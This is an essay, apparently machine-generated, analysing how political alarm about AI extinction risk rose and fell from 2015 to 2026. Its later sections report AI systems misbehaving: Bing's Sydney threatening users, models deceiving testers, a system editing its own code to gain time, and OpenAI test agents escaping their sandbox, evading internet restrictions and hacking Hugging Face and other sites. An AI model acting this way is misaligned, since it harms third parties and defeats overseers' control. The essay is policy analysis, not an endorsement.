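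The press coverage was much more alarming than the letter. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed 13 outlets that had reported on it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that the BBC and the technology site CNET had turned it into a story about doom without quoting anyone who had worked on it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped with the letter, said one purpose was to calm the fears that journalists were spreading. After Musk gave the institute $10 million, Popular Science added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had exaggerated the letter, but its organisers were in fact worried.

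Musk's money had the clearest effect. By July, the institute had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). In December, Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

In an October 2016 report on the future of AI, the US government concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Officials reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified: fix today's security, privacy and safety problems and fund some longer-term research. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes the report at length in *White House submissions and report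 on AI safety* (2016). President Obama said that people could watch for signs of general intelligence over three or five decades, and that their children or grandchildren would see it coming and figure it out.

The main professional body for AI researchers had told the White House that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". MIRI still called the outcome very promising because the officials had at least acknowledged the subject, which shows how little people worried about AI expected from governments at the time.

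The officials' reasoning holds only until someone proposes a policy that makes sense mainly if the danger is real, such as licensing the most capable systems. Hardly anyone in government was considering such a policy in 2016. Specialists continued to argue about the book. Etzioni polled AI researchers and claimed that the results refuted Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had ignored the book's explanation of the problem. That October, Hawking repeated his warning at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, as The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* reported. The grants and research centres lasted, but for the next six years AI risk was mainly discussed by the people who worked on it.

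### Lemoine, ChatGPT and Sydney

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had published conversations in which LaMDA described a fear of being turned off. Google said the evidence didn't support his claim, put him on leave and then fired him. Most AI researchers agreed with Google, much of the public discussion mocked Lemoine, and no government took action in response.

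Yudkowsky and Soares use Lemoine's story in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The effect they describe has three steps. First, the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early. Others then dismiss it, correctly, because the technology of the day doesn't justify it. After that, people have learned to ignore the alarm, so it is hard to raise again even when the technology has improved. As evidence, they say that by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were instructing their chatbots to treat their own consciousness as an open question, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as suppressing the claim instead of investigating it. This is a little unfair, since they also say that nobody knows whether the chatbots are conscious.

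The Lemoine effect may be real for claims about machine consciousness, but extinction warnings had a different history. Musk and Hawking raised that alarm early and many researchers dismissed it, yet it returned eight years later with far more force, so early dismissal evidently isn't always permanent. The effect also has no time limit, so its defenders could always say that people will ignore the next warning.

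OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free, worked in a web browser and gained users faster than almost any earlier product. People mostly responded with delight or with worries such as cheating and misinformation, and few politicians mentioned extinction in the first three months. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and Italy's data protection authority had it taken offline for about a month that spring over privacy.

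In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions, and wrote about engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear codes. The story was on front pages within days. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

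The incident soon became a joke, as Gwern recounts in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing, treated it as a bug to patch. Users made memes about Sydney and set its words to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". People also found similar personas in newer models from other companies, probably because developers had trained them on web pages that contained the original chats. Gwern thinks the patches did not fix the underlying problem, and that by then people were too used to Sydney to care.

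The Sydney episode is a better example of the Lemoine effect than the Lemoine episode itself. But it's hard to be sure that Sydney changed nothing, because a much larger alarm began five weeks later.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook) and Musk, who had set up a new AI company that month. More than 30,000 other people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused.

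The letter got heavy coverage, but officials did not immediately take the worst warnings seriously. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary about an article in which Yudkowsky had written that everyone on Earth would die if companies built superintelligence, and people in the room laughed. That week, British ministers published a plan for AI that included no new regulator or law.

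On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, one of the field's founders, had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had signed the 2015 letter, but because it was a request for research, the public could learn little from it about how worried he was.

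Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, and several senators seemed startled to hear a company ask for regulation. In one exchange, the discussion moved from human extinction to jobs. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal described as his own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

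Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a reporter asked about it, the White House press secretary gave a sober answer about reducing AI's risks.

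The British government changed its approach to AI in the same weeks. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of those three companies, and the statement they issued afterwards mentioned existential threats. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

### Bletchley and the executive order

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on AI risk, led by Bengio. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model too dangerous.

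President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before Bletchley. Most of it dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. But one part required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had yet used that much computation. The order's concerns included models that could escape human control through deception. In 2016 the White House had seen no need for a policy on that possibility.

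Even at the peak, officials broadened what they meant by the danger. On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about the threats AI already posed to people's lives. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Her speech was probably partly a rebuke to Sunak's focus on future systems and partly an attempt to build a larger coalition.

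### The retreat

California came closest to turning alarm about AI into binding American law. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers could have been sued if they caused a catastrophe by neglecting these duties. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the US Senate for licensing a year earlier, also opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

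Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The next summit took place in Paris that February. The French hosts had renamed it an "action" summit, and they used it to announce investments. Vice President J. D. Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Days later Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

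The retreat was less complete than the new names suggest. The British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit but kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons. Bengio's report came out in January 2025 as planned. As Downs would have expected, the organisations remained after the excitement that led to their creation had faded.

Trump's election explains the end of the executive order, but not the whole change. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 before the election, and Britain's new Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but then chose to emphasise growth. The burden on companies also mattered. In 2023 governments mostly made declarations and asked companies for information, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed companies to lawsuits. Companies also had much more money by then, and many more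 people in government saw AI as a contest with China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous.

There was also no disaster, and people who had heard in 2023 that AI might kill everyone had spent two years using it for everyday tasks such as writing emails. The Lemoine effect is a plausible part of the explanation. If Anyone Builds It lists several incidents that people had once said would count as warning signs. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic strategically deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. These incidents all became public in the second half of 2024, while governments were losing interest. Yudkowsky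 and Soares concede that the systems were weak and that nobody knows whether the models were deceiving people in earnest or acting out a role. Their claim that the world has done nothing in response to such signs is too strong, given what governments did in 2023, but it is a fair description of how governments treated these incidents.

### The counter-movement of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision, against the wishes of AI companies and the White House.

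The vote is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than its margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties wanted to protect their states' power to make laws. Blackburn had negotiated a shorter moratorium with its main supporter, Ted Cruz, but backed out. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. The result showed that many separate worries about AI could combine to block a measure. The victory was also incomplete, because in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

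On 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill from Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it leaves out most of the liability companies had opposed. Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably see this as a delayed result of the 2023 alarm, since policy ideas that fail during a period of attention sometimes pass later in a weaker form.

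Advocates of a halt were also becoming more direct. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a best-seller, as Bostrom's book had. In October, the Future of Life Institute released a third open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, including those of Hinton and Bengio as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

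The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the call for a ban, which would have ended their main project. DeepMind's founders had signed a call for research in 2015, and the heads of three companies had signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Although the movement had gained a wider range of supporters, it no longer had the support of these executives, who could have acted on its demand themselves.

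### Why attention peaked in 2023

The simplest explanation for the peak is that people could now use the technology. The comparison with 2015 supports this. That alarm also had a best-selling book, famous supporters, an organised campaign and millions of dollars, but there was no product to try, and governments did little. By 2023 a senator could try ChatGPT before a hearing and have it write a speech, which made AI much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

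But the dates don't fit a simple version of this explanation. ChatGPT had been out for four months before extinction became a major subject, and its use kept growing through 2024 and 2025 while official concern declined. Its most important effect may have been on experts. Hinton changed his forecast because of what the new models could do, and then changed other people's minds. ChatGPT also brought in money that companies later spent on opposing regulation, so it contributed to the decline in official concern as well as to the earlier alarm.

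Others emphasise the standing of the people who gave the warning. In 2015 critics complained that Musk and Hawking knew little about AI. *Diary of a Doomer*, a retrospective on LessWrong, answers that Russell had been warning people too but was much less famous. In 2023 the warning came from the field's most honoured researchers and the heads of the companies building AI. This explanation fits the timing best, since the British government changed its position within weeks of Hinton's resignation and after meeting those company heads.

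Scientists' standing doesn't easily explain how politicians responded to warnings about AI after 2023. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics nine days after Newsom vetoed the bill that Hinton had supported. The scientists were as respected as ever, but they were losing, and company heads had stopped asking for strict rules. Politicians may have found the 2023 warning persuasive because the people who stood to lose from regulation seemed to be requesting it, although critics suspected even then that the companies were advertising the power of their products or wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. If the companies' support did make the warning persuasive, a future warning from scientists alone may not have the same effect.

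Organised campaigning is the weakest explanation of the timing. The Future of Life Institute ran open letters in 2015, 2023 and 2025, so the letters alone can't explain why one of those years was different. Campaigning does help explain what governments did once they were paying attention. Researchers and advocates already had proposals for testing models and for using computing power as a threshold, and officials who suddenly wanted an AI policy could use them, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

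The campaigns had less success with voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Of six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger to their own lives. The test compares messages only with each other, so it can't show that extinction warnings have no effect. Still, several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and they had good reason to hope that such warnings would work.

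These explanations mostly complement each other. Usable products convinced some leading researchers, those researchers and the companies convinced officials, and campaigners proposed much of what the officials then did. With only one large peak to study, nobody can say what would have happened if one of these factors had been missing.

### Whether 2023 was a wake-up call

The 2023 alarm was probably a wake-up call for a small group of senior officials. The British government went from publishing a plan with no new law to announcing a global summit on AI safety in about ten weeks. White House responses to AI risk went from laughter in March to reporting requirements in October. The change lasted more than a year and affected decisions, as the working definition requires.

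The claim is weakest where it refers to a "share" of policymakers, because nobody asked a representative sample of them in March 2023 and again that November how highly they ranked AI risk. A few enthusiastic leaders can organize a summit without many of their colleagues agreeing with them. Congress, where a law needs majority support, held hearings and private forums but passed no major law on AI risk. Many of the officials who did act were responding to AI as a whole, and extinction was one of many concerns. The claim is therefore much stronger for Sunak's government and Biden's White House than for policymakers in general.

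The public did not have a wake-up call in 2023. Many people said they were worried about AI when pollsters asked about it, but few Americans mentioned it when asked to name problems themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. That evidence is limited, because someone alarmed by Hinton would be more likely to search for his name than for that phrase. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose because of news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

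## The alarm of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. No such accident had prompted the alarm of 2023. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Specialists were alarmed, but Congress did very little for seven weeks. The political alarm came in the second week of September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive published an essay.

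### The breach

The first public sign of trouble was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. Its engineers had found an intruder in their systems and concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack, but they did not yet know whose agents these were.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. Its researchers had been testing how well several models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. They had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got online, shared discoveries with one another and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

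OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, reports that a team at the company had noticed an agent getting onto the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers but misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had left some things undisclosed.

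OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, whereas Microsoft had treated its chatbot's threats against people in 2023 as a bug to patch. Because OpenAI accepted the alarming interpretation, the incident was harder for others to dismiss. The company may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had already said publicly that someone's agents had attacked it.

Other incidents soon came out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and left each other messages on it. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) noted that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks and had not disclosed it.

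The public therefore learned about the danger in stages over seven weeks, rather than all at once as with Birkland's focusing events. There were also no pictures like those of oiled seabirds after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A French campaigner complained that summer that his country's press had mostly ignored the breach and covered a ban on social media for children under 15 instead.

### A letter and a quiet August

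On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. One version of the statement lists 1,171 names. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), published the next day, gave a slightly higher count.

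John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had described a fire alarm as serving the same purpose. Researchers who had worried privately could now see that senior people at rival companies were worried too and were willing to sign their names to it. OpenAI then endorsed the idea as a company. It predicted that the world would at some point need to pace AI's advance, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

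The letter came a week after OpenAI admitted to the breach, but doesn't mention it. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. This concern was older than the breach, and some of the companies' leaders had been making similar arguments before July. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei from June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The breach probably won the letter more readers and perhaps more signatures.

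Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest training runs and stopped some training of its newest models for about two weeks in August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

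These pauses were short. On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin described as much more capable than its predecessors and harder to monitor.

Specialists kept getting more worried during August. Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and almost everyone else in the industry to explain what had happened. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi wrote that many people had grown far more alarmed as they learned how long the agents had been communicating before anyone understood it. But some people on the forums where AI safety researchers talk had expected something like this, and one joked that everybody would soon be tired of warning shots.

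When Irwin surveyed Congress on 4 September, few members were talking about superintelligence, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban it. The Senate was in recess until the 14th.

### The resignation and the essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030 or so.

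Former employees had issued warnings like this before, but this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three and urged members of Congress to pay attention, while acknowledging that nobody could verify such vague warnings.

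Coxon's post reached an enormous audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with two earlier resignations:

| Who resigned | When | Views of the post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

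X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so 100 million views can come from fewer than 100 million people. But the gap is too large for this way of counting to explain.

Within about two days, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

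Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay giving two reasons why he had changed his mind about slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He thought a swarm of agents that behaved as badly but was more capable could cause a catastrophe. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

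He had opposed a pause in 2023 and still thought he had been right, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, he argued, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they could check the companies' safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step would need government help, because competition law can stop rival companies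 from agreeing to slow down.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

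In 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies declined to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence. In 2026 several of them asked for restraint, though much milder than a ban. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or progress.

### Trump's refusal and the Accord

President Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland. He said that slowing down would hand an advantage to China, that the whole premise was a "sick conspiracy", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to statements collected in *Dario Is Right*, a personal newsletter (Grech, 2026). He also called the warnings a hoax. His response quickly broke up the consensus in Washington and ended any chance of an immediate bipartisan deal, according to the Romanian news site Digi24, summarising Politico's reporting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the former White House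 adviser David Sacks then also played down the danger.

The reaction in China was hostile too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A global slowdown would need the American and Chinese governments to agree, and each had described the proposal as a trick that helped the other side.

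Congress was alarmed but did not act. A headline on 22 September read "As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead" (Oliphant, 2026). Some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to postpone the coming recess until members had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). He did not, and the House went home until November.

The alarm kept spreading elsewhere. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used her annual speech to back the calls for a slower pace. She said that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. In California, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up new oversight standards and to study whether to require an off switch for the most advanced models. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23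 September.

Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". So within two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump was willing to discuss it with China, as long as nobody had to slow AI development.

In the same days, OpenAI said it was pausing training and most other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving the release was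 probably the most expensive decision that any company made during the alarm, and it was a response to the tests rather than to public pressure.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities, work with outside auditors and set up an independent board to oversee the monitoring. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court could enforce it. It cannot have required much, since it was acceptable to both Amodei and Huang, who had accused others of exaggerating the danger a few days before signing.

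It did produce some activity. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and have the board meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

### The election and its aftermath

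Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) took this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy.

That reading is probably too generous. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) thought it unclear how much AI had affected the results for Congress, even though they work for the Center for AI Safety and would have welcomed such a mandate. They put the figure at 56% but noted that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who also advocates strict rules, ranked AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause of the swing against Republicans.

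The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and voters had many more chances to vote on data centres than on AI itself. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 41 local measures about data centres were on the ballot, and that all but one passed in a form that halted or restricted building. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. These votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because people may oppose data centres for local reasons such as noise.

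Campaigners chose this deliberately. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, reported that pro-regulation groups spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The pro-regulation groups turned the fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children's safety and above all data centres. Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres, after running none between 2020 and 2024. This was politically sensible, given how badly messages about extinction did in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but it makes the election nearly useless for measuring concern about AI risk.

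A month later attention in Washington remained high, but its immediate cause had changed. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Congress questioned him at hearings in the first week of December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) connected the scandal to wider calls for AI legislation, but it was mainly about chips and China.

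Legislators were also writing serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) described three proposals that would let a federal regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones. None had passed. Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Why the peak came in September

The breach, the insiders' warnings and an existing backlash against the industry each have a claim to have caused the September peak.

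OpenAI's account and Amodei's essay both support the breach as an explanation for the alarm. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The breach also changed laboratories' behaviour well before Coxon resigned. But the timing doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, seven weeks before the resignation, and someone forecasting from the incident alone would have expected Congress to react in July.

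The delay may be partly due to how slowly the facts emerged. The detailed reports came out only on 26 August and the German incident on 4 September, when half of Congress was away. If Congress had been sitting, it might have responded to the news without prompting from Coxon. This is hard to rule out, but the Senate was still in recess when his post went viral, and Cruz reacted within two days.

The insiders' testimony fits the dates much better. People also need no technical knowledge to form a view on whether a frightened engineer means what he says, whereas few voters can assess whether an escaped agent is a serious danger. In a poll that September, people in six countries tended to think laboratory staff believed their warnings and were not just marketing their products.

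But testimony alone had achieved much less before. Leike and Sharma had also resigned over safety, and Leike was far better known than Coxon. The obvious difference is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed his account while still working at the company, and their chief executive called for a slowdown the same week. In 2023, too, officials responded once scientists and company heads were giving the same warning. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest a warning has much more effect when the people it accuses agree with it.

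Lichtenberg prefers the third explanation, that Coxon's warning was much the same as earlier ones but reached people who were already angry at the industry. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no such backlash for his warning to draw on. In February and March 2026, three sets of polling and tracking data showed majorities turning against data centres, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices.

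Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. A detail as trivial as which account shared a post first can start the process. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way about whether he was right.

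The backlash can help explain why the alarm grew so large, but not why it started in September. Most people already opposed data centres by March, and in July the breach gave them a good reason to distrust the companies building them, but no comparable alarm followed. The alarm also spread to Europe, where American electricity bills can't have been the cause, though several European countries have data-centre disputes of their own.

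Comparing the resignations of Coxon and Sharma doesn't settle the question, because any of several developments between them could explain the difference. Public opinion turned against data centres, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees signed a letter and a much more capable model came out.

The most plausible account combines all three explanations, each applying at a different point. The breach mattered most to people who understood it, and it gave Amodei, Altman and others a concrete reason to say publicly what some of them had been saying privately. Their statements then frightened politicians who had paid little attention to the breach. Anger about data centres helped spread the warnings and gave campaigners an issue that voters could act on in November. Coxon fits this account least well, because he publicly complained about companies racing each other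 and might well have resigned in September even if the agents had never escaped.

### Exaggerated, self-serving or too weak

Critics who thought the alarm exaggerated pointed to how little harm had occurred. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, called it a classic technology panic, with few bad effects today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that at least a third of people in five of the six countries Politico surveyed rarely or never used AI, and he expected their fear to fade with experience. Amodei had already conceded that the breach hurt nobody and cost little. His case rested on a forecast of what the same behaviour would do in a more capable system, so Chilson could reasonably ask for more evidence. Chilson's own prediction that experience will calm people looks doubtful, since Americans had become more negative about AI after four years of experience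 with chatbots.

Others suspected the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and saw this as a reason not to let the competitors write the rules. This is a better objection than the claim that the warnings were advertising, because it applies even if Amodei was sincere.

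Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted that his finance chief had already told employees a listing might come in 2027, which makes the announcement weaker evidence of his sincerity than it seemed. Shelving a finished model is harder to explain as a sales tactic.

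A third group thought the response was far too weak. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and protesters from PauseAI gathered outside the European Parliament. One of them said he would not board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was less struck by the resignation than by the reaction of employees who agreed with it. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. Under Kingdon's theory of policy windows, that complaint is serious, because attention usually fades before anyone can draft a proposal. The proposals that were ready, such as outside auditors, were modest, and the Accord adopted them.

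### Laboratories, governments and the public

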